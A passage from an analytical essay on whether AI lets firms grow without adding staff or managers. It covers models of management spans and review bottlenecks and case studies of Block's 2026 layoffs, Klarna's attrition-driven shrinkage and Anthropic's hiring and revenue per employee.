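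Some of the extra code piles up at review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests. They reached that target in ten months. Junior and senior developers made similar gains, but most of the gains came from newer parts of the software and hardly any from old ones. This matters for large firms, which tend to have a lot of old software.

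The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled along with output. If 100 developers each spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' work, reviewing twice as many changes with the same care would take another 500 hours a week, the work of 12 or 13 people. The company could have hired that many people and still had a headcount elasticity of only about 0.13. Instead, it let AI do more of the reviewing. Automated reviews soon covered more changes than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

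Quality at the company has not visibly fallen so far, since developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of changes than before. If that lasts, review was a bottleneck that the company could remove with more AI, as optimists would expect. But these measures count only the mistakes that somebody notices. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who found an invalid physical calculation in an AI agent's code, although the code had passed its numerical tests. It also cites a study in which AI sped up development at first but left the code permanently more complex, which makes later changes harder. Developers at the company also chose when and how much to use AI, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

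Even a well-reviewed change may be worth little to customers. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with people who build AI agents for software work. One interviewee said that AI had clearly increased the amount of code at their organisation, but that there was no way to put a monetary value on it. Another warned that one developer's speed "can slow down the entire project team", because colleagues have to review and maintain that developer's code.

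Bessen's figures for the US software industry measure software output per developer rather than lines of code, so they are closer to what reaches customers. Output per developer grew only about two percentage points a year faster from 2022 to 2025 than before. For most of that period, agents could not yet do a day's work on their own, so the 2026 figures will be a better test of whether an eightfold increase in code can speed up output growth more than slightly.

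## Whether AI can take over coordination and management

Managers, like the software company's code reviewers, spend much of their time keeping up with other people's work. They find out what each team is doing and tell people what others need from them. If AI could do this, a firm could grow without adding managers in proportion, and its other staff would spend less time in meetings. Sceptics reply that managers do much more than pass on information.

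### Hierarchy as a way to move information

In their March 2026 essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha argue that firms have layers of managers because one person can keep track of only a few others. They trace the arrangement to the Roman army, which put soldiers in groups of eight under one leader and combined those groups, through three further layers, into a legion of about 5,000. Each officer collected reports from below and passed orders down. American railways borrowed the system from the US Army in the 1840s and 1850s, and other companies followed. If each manager has fewer people, the firm needs more layers, and information moves more slowly.

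Dorsey and Botha's historical example doesn't quite fit their claim that a leader can manage between three and eight people, since its centurions and legion commanders each have ten units below them. Their modern cases are more persuasive. Spotify tried small self-directed teams but returned to more conventional management as it grew, and the games company Valve struggled to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha conclude that such firms had nothing to replace managers in passing on information, and that AI can now do this.

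Block's staff work remotely, so most decisions, designs and discussions leave a written record. An AI system would use these records to maintain a "company world model", a constantly updated picture of what each team is building and what is holding it up. A second model would use payments through Block's products to work out what customers need. In one example from the essay, AI detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal dip in cash and offers it a short-term loan before the owner looks for one. If Block lacked a component needed for such an offer, it would go on the list of things to build, which product managers normally draw up.

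People would then fill three roles, with no permanent middle managers. Specialists would build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" would each take charge of a problem, such as merchants leaving, for perhaps 90 days and draw staff from several teams. Player-coaches would do technical work and help colleagues develop.

Dorsey and Botha say Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break. They also want people to make ethical and high-stakes decisions. Their plan is more modest than Patel's idea of replacing every middle manager at Google with a copy of its chief executive.

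### Authority, coaching and blame

Suppose two of Block's responsible individuals want the same five engineers for the next 90 days. Both could use the company model to see what the engineers are doing and estimate what each project would earn. But both have authority to claim the engineers, so someone else has to decide. Block's top executives would become a bottleneck if they settled every such dispute, and anyone below them who did it would be a manager, whatever their job title.

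Managers also train people. Fortune (2026) reports that coaching and mentoring are the first things to be cut when a manager has 12 people instead of six. Even if the manager spends the same total time coaching, each person gets half as much. Player-coaches may have less time still, because they also do technical work. A firm that removed managers could look more productive for years before it noticed a shortage of people ready for senior jobs.

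Someone must also answer for the results. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that AI agents often make work cheaper to put together without making it equally cheaper to defend. If only an expert can tell whether the work is good enough, the firm still needs the expert. According to the paper, this problem should shrink where it exists only because nobody has invested in checking tools. But better tools would not settle who takes the blame for a bad decision.

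Still, these duties may take up less of a manager's week than chasing updates does. In Fortune (2026), the analyst Mark Vena says that "a lot of management became workflow babysitting" and that AI agents do this very well. The dispute is partly about how much of a manager's time goes on such work. A manager with seven staff might spend five hours a week on each. If AI takes over all the tracking of work and relaying of information, the manager can handle 23 people if those tasks took three and a half of the five hours, but only ten if they took one and a half.

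### How far spans can widen

Farach's model, which the discussion of flatter firms touched on, makes the same point in general form. Each employee takes up a share c of a manager's time, and

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK).

Here c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm has for coordination, and γ is how effective that AI is. The floor, f, covers decisions that still need a person. The largest possible span of control is 1/c. The table uses values from Farach's illustrations, with c₀ at 0.3 and γ at 1:

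| Amount of AI (K) | Span with no floor | Span with a floor of 0.06 | Managers per 100 workers, with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 43 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 10 | 37 | 12 | 9 |
| 100 | 337 | 16 | 7 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 16.7 | 6 |

Farach chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, and nobody has measured the floor in a real firm. In the model, a firm with enough AI could expand almost indefinitely without new managers if there were no floor. With a floor, it can do so only until spans approach the ceiling. Management then grows in proportion to the workforce again, with about six more managers for every 100 extra workers.

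The floor contains decisions that commit the firm to one course when the alternatives are hard to test first. In Farach's example, AI can draft a newspaper's routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. Easier experiments lower the floor. If AI can build two versions of a product in an afternoon, the manager can compare them instead of guessing which is better.

Such decisions do seem hard for AI. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026) built from choices that people faced in software and research projects. AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% of the time when it emerged only after substantial further work. The benchmark doesn't include people's scores, so it doesn't show whether managers would do better.

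The September 2026 version of Farach's paper corrects an earlier version's claims that managers' pay always becomes unequal faster when AI helps skilled managers more, and that a floor would make little difference. In the new version, if all managers have the same floor, their spans eventually reach the same ceiling and the pay gaps between them disappear.

### Who checks the AI's work

Farach assumes AI reduces a manager's workload. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, consider AI that makes plausible mistakes, so someone has to check its output. They build on Garicano's theory of workers who pass harder problems to experts.

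In one version, AI solves the easiest problems and workers check its answers. Suppose a problem takes a worker an hour, and a question takes up 30 minutes of an expert's time. Checking an AI answer takes 24 minutes, redoing a wrong one takes 48, and AI is wrong 10% of the time. With the wages that Xu and colleagues use in their illustrations, the most profitable way to solve the same number of problems is:

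| Share of problems AI solves | Workers | Experts | Workers per expert | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 3.4 | 130 |
| 50% | 74 | 23 | 3.3 | 97 |
| 80% | 58 | 10 | 5.8 | 68 |
| 90% | 53 | 5 | 10.6 | 58 |

At first the span of control narrows slightly, because AI replaces workers while many hard problems still go to experts. It widens later, as AI takes on harder problems. Workers can check only what they understand, so the firm hires workers who know more, and they consult experts less. Total staff falls in every row, so the span of control is a poor guide to how many people a firm needs. When AI solves half the problems, the firm needs a quarter fewer people, but its spans are almost the same as before.

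In another version, AI helps workers attempt problems that are too hard for them. The workers can't check those answers, so experts have to. The firm saves money by hiring less knowledgeable workers, who need the experts more often. If an expert takes 48 minutes to explain an answer and 18 to check one, the number of experts per 100 workers rises from 28 to 31 before falling to 26 as AI improves. The number of workers stays at 100 because the basic model assumes this kind of help doesn't make them faster.

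In the 2025 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues found that more reliable AI could narrow managers' spans of control, and that having managers check AI's work could widen them despite adding to their workload. In the March 2026 version, they conclude that spans first narrow and then widen in all four ways of using AI that they consider. They therefore advise firms not to remove managers early, when firms may need at least as many experts as before.

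That advice depends on people continuing to check AI's work, but people at the software company increasingly left the checking to AI. If AI could reliably check its own work or that of other AI, a firm would need fewer workers to check answers in the first version and fewer experts in the second.

### Larger firms or smaller ones

Cheaper coordination could also change which work a firm does itself and which it buys from others. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, separate the cost of connecting AI agents from the cost of checking their work. Connecting every pair of 100 agents takes 4,950 links, by the same arithmetic as Brooks's teams. If all the agents use a common standard, each needs only one link, or 100 in total. The cost of checking still grows with the number of tasks. For a task that involves k agents it is

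b × k^γ + d × q × k².

The first term covers checks on each agent separately. Its exponent, γ (different from Farach's γ), is below 1 if the firm can reuse its tests. The second term covers checks that the agents' results agree with one another, and q is the share of agents whose results have to agree. If γ is 0.5 and q stays the same, going from 4 agents to 16 doubles the first term but multiplies the second by 16.

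Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect agents to work together well when they mostly read information or make reversible changes, but much less well in core accounting ledgers and payment settlement. At a payments company like Block, telling staff what other teams are doing would be easier for a model than moving customers' money. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, and so far they have only early, anecdotal support for their theory.

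They predict that firms will be larger where knowledge changes slowly, as in logistics, because AI lets managers supervise more people. In law, medicine and software, they expect firms to buy more work from small specialists, which can spread the cost of keeping up to date across many clients. A firm that bought more work this way would have few employees for its revenue, but some of the work would have moved to other firms, as with outsourcing.

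Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict that AI will make firms larger and more centralised. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because nobody at the centre can gather what people on the spot know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and by letting headquarters handle far more data.

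In their model, a firm has N local units and its headquarters can handle K of them. Joint direction multiplies the return on a local manager's effort by λ, and a manager acting alone would still get a share α of the ordinary return. Central control is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 shops and an α of 0.2, joint direction has to make local effort 12 times as productive for the condition to hold if headquarters can handle only ten shops. If headquarters can handle all 100, a 21% improvement is enough.

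In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields centralised its decisions, using a computer system to set when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". The shops still had managers, so centralising decisions doesn't necessarily reduce their number. A firm can also grow its sales without employing more people.

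Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also see reasons for some decisions to stay local. AI struggles with rare situations, people on site often read a customer's mood better than AI does, and the law may require a person to decide. They expect the first two reasons to matter less as AI improves.

Bloom and colleagues (2014), whose results Farach summarises, found that earlier information technology moved decisions down to staff, while communication technology moved them up to headquarters. Employees don't need to ask the boss when they can look up an answer, but they may ask more often if the boss is easy to reach. AI both answers employees' questions and keeps headquarters informed, so its effect on who makes decisions could vary between firms.

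### What has happened to teams and layers

AI-native firms, which are organised around AI from their founding, have fewer managers. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares US venture-backed startups and companies from the accelerator Y Combinator. AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same industry and age. The shares of managers and entry-level workers in their staff were each about 15% lower. Their hierarchies were also half a seniority level flatter, yet investors valued them about as highly as the other startups.

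Most of the difference in size between AI-native startups and ordinary ones comes from employees who aren't managers. If an ordinary startup has 40 employees, including six managers, a comparable AI-native one has 30, including about four. AI-native startups may also have fewer layers of management partly because they are small, since small firms need few layers whatever tools they use. Valuations are weak evidence about output because they reflect what investors hope for.

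AI also seems to have made these firms smaller by changing what they sell more than by managing their staff. AI built into the product predicted smaller teams, but job advertisements that mentioned AI tools for employees did not. Gamma, for example, serves millions of users with about 30 employees because customers make their own presentations with its software. A design agency would have to assign people to each order and coordinate them. Gamma avoids that work, so its small team is little evidence of whether AI could coordinate the staff of a large bank.

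In other research on startups, reported by the US business school UNC Kenan-Flagler, junior jobs that consist mostly of carrying out tasks shrank the most as firms adopted generative AI. Senior and managerial jobs were less affected.

Founders' estimates of how many staff AI saves them vary widely. Colaiacovo and Koning (2026), in *Delegating to AI*, surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups with an average of 16 employees. Founders who used AI estimated that without it they would need 55% more staff on average to produce the same output. The median estimate was 17%, and the most common was zero. Founders who had deliberately built AI into their workflows gave an average of 91%, compared with 24% for those whose staff used it informally. Those who had built it in were also more likely to report better coordination and fewer questions passed up to managers.

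These are founders' guesses, and firms that integrate AI may differ in other ways. The survey also included an experiment on handing over customer service, in which founders who read optimistic information about AI's performance became about 4 percentage points more willing to leave the work to AI alone than those who read pessimistic information. But founders with the same view of AI's abilities differed widely in what they would delegate. On average, founders put the chance of giving the work to people with AI at 74%, and to AI alone at 39%. Firms may therefore adopt better AI in management more slowly than its abilities would allow.

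For large companies, Farach cites Ewens and Giroud (2025), who studied more than 3,100 US public firms and found that they cut management layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that the share of mid-level and senior employees fell at firms that invested in AI. Neither result shows how much of the managers' work AI took over.

According to Gallup, the average number of people reporting to a US manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2013. Much of the increase since 2013 came before firms had generative AI. Little has changed for most managers, however. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that the median team still has five or six people and that growth in very large teams explains the latest rise. In Gallup's figures, given in HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026), 66% of managers have fewer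 than ten direct reports and 13% have 25 or more.

Small firms have changed more. Gusto's *The Manager Mass Exodus* uses the payroll company's own records, because most labour data don't identify who manages people. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) gives Gusto's figures for 8,500 small businesses, which had nearly six employees per manager in 2025, up from a little over three in 2019. If the number of other staff stays the same, this change cuts total headcount by roughly a tenth. When managers left, many of the firms gave their teams to someone else instead of hiring replacements. Axios found it unclear whether AI was doing the departed managers' work, since firms also wanted to cut costs. A year later, Fortune reported that many organisations still lacked the systems to automate coordination at scale.

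### When AI coordinates AI

A firm that uses many AI agents has to coordinate them too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question. The number will depend on the task and how serious mistakes would be. If it is small, supervising agents could create as much management work as AI removes elsewhere.

One way around this is to use fewer agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which teams of agents often did no better than one strong agent and were sometimes less accurate. A single agent with all the relevant information doesn't need to coordinate with others. But models have improved a great deal since those studies, and a single agent still can't do everything in a large firm.

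Another option is to let AI supervise. Klein and Wieczorek suggest that one coordinating system could in theory manage millions of specialised agents, because it would check their results instead of directing each step. But they also cite research in which agents' success at tasks varied by more than 50% with the design and content of the apps they were using, so an agent that works reliably in one setting may need closer supervision in another.

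Klein and Wieczorek also list liability for agents' mistakes as an unsolved problem. A firm could keep a hierarchy with fewer human managers by making an agent the coordinator, but a person would probably still have to answer for what the agents did. Farach suggests that when people supervise AI agents, routine monitoring may keep pace with the number of agents while consequential decisions still take up the supervisors' attention. If each agent added such decisions, the number of agents per supervisor would be limited too, and a firm that grew by adding agents would eventually need more supervisors.

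## What happened at Block, Klarna and Anthropic

In February 2026 Block set out to keep growing with little more than half its staff. Klarna had already cut its workforce by a slightly larger share, but more slowly, mostly by not replacing people who left. Anthropic, which sells AI that other firms hope to use instead of hiring, added more than 4,000 people in under two years. Revenue per employee rose steeply at all three, for different reasons.

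### Block before the cut

Block runs Square, which handles card payments for small businesses, and Cash App, a phone app for payments, banking and small loans. It measures its output by gross profit because its revenue includes the full price of the bitcoin it sells to customers. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit grew by 22% while revenue grew by 10%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026).

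Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, gives figures from Amrita Ahuja, who is Block's chief financial officer and chief operating officer:

| Year | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about $500,000 |
| 2024 | $750,000 |
| 2025 | $1 million |
| 2026 (target) | about $2 million |

The ratio barely changed while Block grew from a few thousand employees to about 13,000, so its headcount elasticity in those years was close to 1. Ahuja attributes the ratio's rise since then to AI and says the cut was not "about bloat".

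In late 2023, by contrast, Dorsey had written that the company's growth had "far outpaced" that of its business and revenue. Block then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. The first round came months before Block's own AI agent, Goose, went into regular use. A smaller headcount also explains part of the 2025 rise in gross profit per employee. That figure grew by about a third while gross profit grew by 17%, so headcount must have fallen by roughly 12%.

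The same arithmetic applies to Block's 2026 target of $12.6 billion in gross profit. That would be $1.26 million per employee with a staff of 10,000, and is $2.1 million with 6,000. Most of the doubling is therefore a direct result of the layoffs. AI contributed to the extent that it helps Block keep growing after them.

A technology company that has hired too many people can sometimes cut staff and still grow without much help from AI. Meta ended 2023 with 22% fewer employees than a year earlier, and its revenue for the year rose 16%, long before AI agents could do a day's work. Block cut about twice as large a share of its staff, so over-hiring is less convincing as the only explanation, though it probably made the cut easier.

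### Growth after the cut

Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 26 February announced that the company would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Dorsey told shareholders that a much smaller team using Block's AI tools "can do more and do it better". Block's growth had been accelerating for a year, and the business was not in trouble.

Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 7 May has gross profit and lending for the five quarters to March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026) and 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026) report gross profit for the next two. The last column shows growth in the amount that Cash App lent to consumers:

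| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in consumer lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $2.29 billion | 9% | 32% |
| Q2 2025 | $2.54 billion | 14% | 40% |
| Q3 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% | 51% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | 69% |
| Q1 2026 (cut announced in February) | $2.91 billion | 27% | 82% |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | 59% |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% | 40% |

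Block's growth did not visibly suffer in the first seven months after it cut more than 40% of its staff. Soon after the cut, the company expected gross profit to grow by 18% in 2026, and by November it expected 22%. Companies often set forecasts they can beat, but a serious breakdown in service or product development would probably have shown up by then.

Slower damage from the cut would not have shown up in Block's results yet. In his February letter, Dorsey described the 2025 results as "just beginning to reflect" that year's faster product development, which implies a delay of some months between building a product and earning money from it. By the same reasoning, part of the profit in 2026 came from work done by the old staff of 10,000. Block's forecasts imply growth of about 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, and it expects at least 15% in 2027. If it achieves that with around 6,000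 people, it will have grown for a full year with a headcount elasticity near 0, which would be better evidence than the quarters just after the cut.

### How much of Block's growth came from lending

The growth rates of gross profit and lending both rose through 2025, peaked in the first quarter of 2026 and then fell. The staff cut coincided with the peak, but the rates had started rising a year earlier.

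Block's Financial Solutions category includes its loans and services such as instant transfers. In the first quarter of 2026, it accounted for $436 million of the $619 million rise in gross profit, or about 70%. Gross profit from the rest of the business grew by about 12%, which was about half the overall rate and close to the 11% or so recorded in the last quarter before the layoffs.

Lending can grow quickly without many new employees because software approves and collects most small loans, but it needs capital. Block put $2.8 billion into expanding its lending products in the twelve months to March 2026. Part of its apparent output per employee is therefore a return on capital, as when a JPMorgan trading desk earns more with the same people because it has more capital to trade.

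Gross profit also makes lending look more productive than it is, because Block deducts bad loans later, as an operating expense. In the third quarter of 2026, Block's losses on transactions and loans rose by 65.6%, to $602 million, 品傳媒 reported. Subtracting these losses from gross profit in both years reduces growth from 22% to about 15%, which is still fast for a company with 40% fewer staff.

AI may have helped the lending business too. Ahuja told Estrada that building a risk model for loans used to take a full quarter, and that Block had built one in a fraction of that time. Better models could let Block lend to more people at the same loss rate, and it reported that losses within each group of borrowers were in line with its expectations. But Block was also making more customers eligible for loans, which raises lending with or without AI. The economy also had an influence. *Block raises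 full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) attributes the third-quarter results to Cash App and steady consumer spending.

Most of the growth came from earning more per customer. Cash App had 60 million monthly users in September 2026, only 4% more than a year earlier. Block's experience may not apply to firms that grow mainly by adding customers, because they need more extra support staff than a firm whose customer numbers hardly change.

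### Code changes and incidents

Block's best evidence that AI made its staff more productive comes from engineering. Block told shareholders that by mid-April 2026 each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many code changes as in January. AI tools reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes in the first half of April. One of them, Builderbot, made 15% of the changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them.

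The figure is a ratio, so it rises when engineers leave. If Block dismissed engineers at the same rate as everyone else, its total number of code changes still rose by about 50% (2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5), with far fewer engineers. The increase would be larger if engineering lost a smaller share of its staff than other departments, and smaller if it lost more. Some of the increase may come from engineers splitting work into smaller changes, which AI makes easy.

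Incidents per change fell at Block as it produced more code. The rate was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter. These figures imply that the rate had already halved during 2025, when Block still had its full staff. The company credits both AI and a general effort to improve reliability. Small changes are also less likely to cause an incident than large ones, so a shift to smaller changes could lower the rate even if the damage per line of code stayed the same.

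Even if these gains are real, they apply only to building software. Ahuja put the gain per engineer between September 2025 and March 2026 at 40%, which is not enough by itself to replace 40% of a workforce. If each member of a team does 40% more, the team can do the same work with about 29% fewer people (1/1.4 ≈ 0.71). Block must have expected further gains, dropped some work, or had more staff than it needed.

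In the autumn Block began selling Builderlab, a platform based on the AI tools it had built for its own staff. Block's business lead, Owen Jennings, said the fourth quarter of 2026 would be the first in which the company earned revenue directly from AI tools, according to 品傳媒. Sales of those tools therefore explain none of its growth up to September.

### What the cut cost and saved

By the end of September, Block had recorded $495 million of restructuring charges for the February plan, within its forecast of $450 million to $500 million. Baller Alert reports that Block expects the plan to save $800 million to $900 million a year. That is roughly $210,000 a year for each job cut, and the savings would cover the charges in about seven months.

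Some headlines are misleading about these costs. Block's first-quarter operating loss included $852 million of charges, which covered both the layoffs and money set aside for legal claims. In the third quarter Block took another $435 million of charges, mostly for legal claims, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026).

Block's spending on product development fell by far less than its headcount. In the first quarter of 2026, it rose by 37% from a year earlier under standard accounting rules because it included severance pay. Without such one-off items, it fell by 9%. The third quarter is a better guide because only about a month of the first quarter came after the layoffs, but the fall was still only 11%, to $636 million. Block may have kept a larger share of its developers than of its other staff. Some of the money may also have moved from wages to computing, since Block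 said that higher software and cloud costs had offset part of its saving on staff in the first quarter.

Profit improved much more. Operating income, excluding one-off items, rose from $480 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $923 million a year later. 24/7 Wall St. attributes almost all of this rise to Cash App's lending business. But if Block was saving money at the rate it expects, the layoffs contributed around $210 million a quarter, nearly half of the increase. The rest came from growth, net of increases in other costs. Cutting staff would have raised profits even if AI had added nothing to output.

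### Where Block kept hiring, and the cuts in November

While Block cut thousands of jobs, it added salespeople. According to *Block, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, its field sales force, which visits restaurants and shops, grew from almost no one to over 100 people by late 2025. Block expanded the team again in early 2026, in the United States and abroad, and its spending on sales and marketing rose by 22% in the first quarter, excluding one-off items. Ahuja told investors in August that Block was still growing field sales.

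This is consistent with the idea that persuading a restaurant owner to change payment systems is a bottleneck AI has not removed. It also fits the view that cheaper work in one department lets a firm expand another. But a few hundred salespeople would replace only a fraction of the 4,000 jobs Block cut.

Block also pays independent sales organisations, whose staff are not part of its headcount, to sign up businesses for Square. It had 70 of these partners in late 2025 and more than 140 by the spring of 2026, and said in August that it had more than 200.

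Dorsey wrote that he wanted a single large cut in February because repeated rounds destroy morale, focus and trust. On 4 November, the day after it reported record quarterly gross profit, Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, reports that the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. The number of job cuts is not public. The internal notice referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI by name.

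AI can most easily replace people in these kinds of jobs, so Block may have made the new cuts because its tools had improved since February. It is equally possible that the February cut had been a guess that the company was now correcting, or that managers wanted to protect profits as growth slowed. Block had not reached a stable headcount by the end of 2026. Cutting risk staff while loan losses are rising is also dangerous, and any harm will take time to assess because a borrower may stop paying long after the loan is made.

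### Klarna halved its staff but not its wage bill

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. Its workforce fell 47%, from 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 to 2,907 in late 2025, while its quarterly revenue doubled. Revenue per employee therefore rose to about 3.8 times its old level.

Pay rose as well. The average cost of an employee went from $126,000 to $203,000 a year. Multiplying by headcount gives a wage bill of about $696 million at the start and $590 million at the end:

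| | 2022 | Late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5,527 | 2,907 | −47% |
| Average pay | $126,000 | $203,000 | +61% |
| Implied wage bill | $696 million | $590 million | −15% |

Klarna's workforce shrank by 47%, but its wage bill fell by only 15%. Multiplying the reduction of 2,620 employees by the old average salary gives a saving of $330 million a year, about three times the actual figure. Wages per dollar of revenue still fell by nearly 60%.

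Average pay could have risen for two reasons. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, promised staff a share of the savings from AI in their pay, and the mix of employees probably changed too. If the 2,620 people whose jobs disappeared had earned $80,000 on average, the others would have averaged about $167,000 from the start, and more than half of the increase would have happened without anyone getting a raise. In that case, Klarna mostly stopped employing people for its lower-paid work, as the substitution argument predicts.

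Most of the reduction came through attrition. Siemiatkowski has said that about 20% of staff leave each year, as at other technology companies, and Klarna largely stopped hiring in late 2023. Headcount fell from 5,527 to 2,907 over about three years, or 19% a year, so attrition alone could account for nearly all of this. It fell about 21% a year to 3,422 at the end of 2024, then kept falling at about the same rate. If improvements in AI had determined how many people Klarna needed, headcount would probably have dropped faster when the tools got better. The steady fall looks more like a policy of not replacing people, which AI may have made easier to sustain.

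Klarna also had financial reasons to shrink. In 2022 it was making losses, and investors valued it at $6.7 billion, about 85% less than a year before. It cut about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The company would probably have shrunk or grown its staff more slowly even without AI. But doubling revenue with half the staff is much harder to explain by cost-cutting alone, because companies that cut this deeply usually have trouble growing.

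### The agents Klarna never employed

Klarna's best-known use of AI is a customer service assistant built with OpenAI and launched in early 2024. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of all Klarna's service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and cut the average time to resolve a query from eleven minutes to less than two. By late 2025 the company said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

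Klarna's assistant mainly reduced payments to the outside contractors who supplied most of the company's service agents. Klarna's headcount would have been much the same without the assistant, so it would be wrong to credit it with 853 of the 2,620 lost posts, about a third.

The claim of 853 agents is an estimate of how many people Klarna would have needed to handle the same conversations. Some customers probably ask a chatbot questions they would never have waited in a queue to ask a person. If a fifth of the conversations were like this, the assistant would have replaced about 680 agents.

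In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. The company began recruiting remote customer service agents who could choose their own hours, so that anyone who wanted to speak to a person could. The AI assistant still went on to handle more work and headcount kept falling, although some news reports treated the hiring as a retreat from AI. Klarna seems to have found a limit to how much AI service customers would accept, while still leaving most simple questions to the assistant. Because the new agents work much like contractors, adding more of them would not necessarily raise Klarna's headcount.

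Klarna's business also changed in 2024, when it sold Klarna Checkout, which ran the payment pages of online shops, for about $520 million. The sale could have raised or lowered revenue per employee, but it makes the doubling of revenue slightly more impressive, because Klarna had to replace the lost income. Klarna also expanded its longer-term loans to American shoppers. As at Block, lending revenue can grow faster than the work of serving customers, and losses on the loans come later.

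### Anthropic hired fast, and its revenue grew faster

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. These figures come from its S-1, the filing a company makes in the United States before selling shares to the public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Revenue per employee over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

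| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| Staff costs | about $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion | 5.9-fold |
| Computing and infrastructure | not given | $8.95 billion | not given |

Headcount grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, while revenue grew 14-fold a year. This gives a headcount elasticity of roughly 0.37, assuming that headcount grew at an even pace. A 14-fold rise is the same as 265 successive rises of 1%, and headcount has to rise by about 0.37% at each of those steps to grow 2.7-fold. (The formula is the logarithm of 2.7 divided by the logarithm of 14.) Dividing the percentage increases, 170% by 1,300%, would give 0.13, which is misleading for changes this large.

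Anthropic's staff costs grew much faster than its headcount. Revenue rose by $15.1 billion and staff costs by $2.6 billion, or about 17 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Roughly $1.9 billion of the increase in staff costs was pay in shares, and $510 million was pay in cash. The cost of paying in shares depends on the company's value, which had risen sharply, so staff costs overstate how much more labour Anthropic used. But the headcount elasticity of 0.37 understates what that labour cost. The elasticity is about 0.67 when calculated from staff costs.

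Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, 2.8 times what it spent on staff. The increase in computing costs can't exceed their total, so it was at most 59 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Even if Anthropic had spent twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, the increase would still be 44 cents. Spending on computing therefore rose far more with revenue than spending on staff did, as the view that AI lets firms grow without hiring would predict. Deducting computing costs at the early 2026 rate reduces revenue per employee from $6.6 million to about $3 million.

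But Anthropic sells computing, and a customer who asks its models for more work uses more of its chips. Its sales could therefore grow without a matching increase in staff even if nobody at Anthropic used AI at work. Its engineers do use AI heavily, as their eightfold increase in code suggests, but the gain in revenue per employee can't be used to separate their productivity from the demand for its products.

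Anthropic's hiring may be more surprising. The company added about 200 employees a month, even though it has early access to its own best models and more reason than most firms to show that they can replace staff. At that pace, more than 60% of its staff had been there for less than a year, and many were probably working on products and research that had not yet earned anything. This could be evidence that even a company with the best AI still needs people to grow, or it could be a temporary effect of demand that grew so fast that the company hired in every department at once. If revenue growth slows while these new employees settle in, revenue per employee could stop rising or fall.

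### Lovable and the limits of small teams

Lovable, a Swedish startup whose AI builds apps and websites from written descriptions, attracted attention for earning a lot of revenue with few employees. It then grew from 45 employees to 146 while its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) quadrupled. Revenue per employee rose by only 23%, and headcount elasticity, calculated the same way as Anthropic's, was about 0.85.

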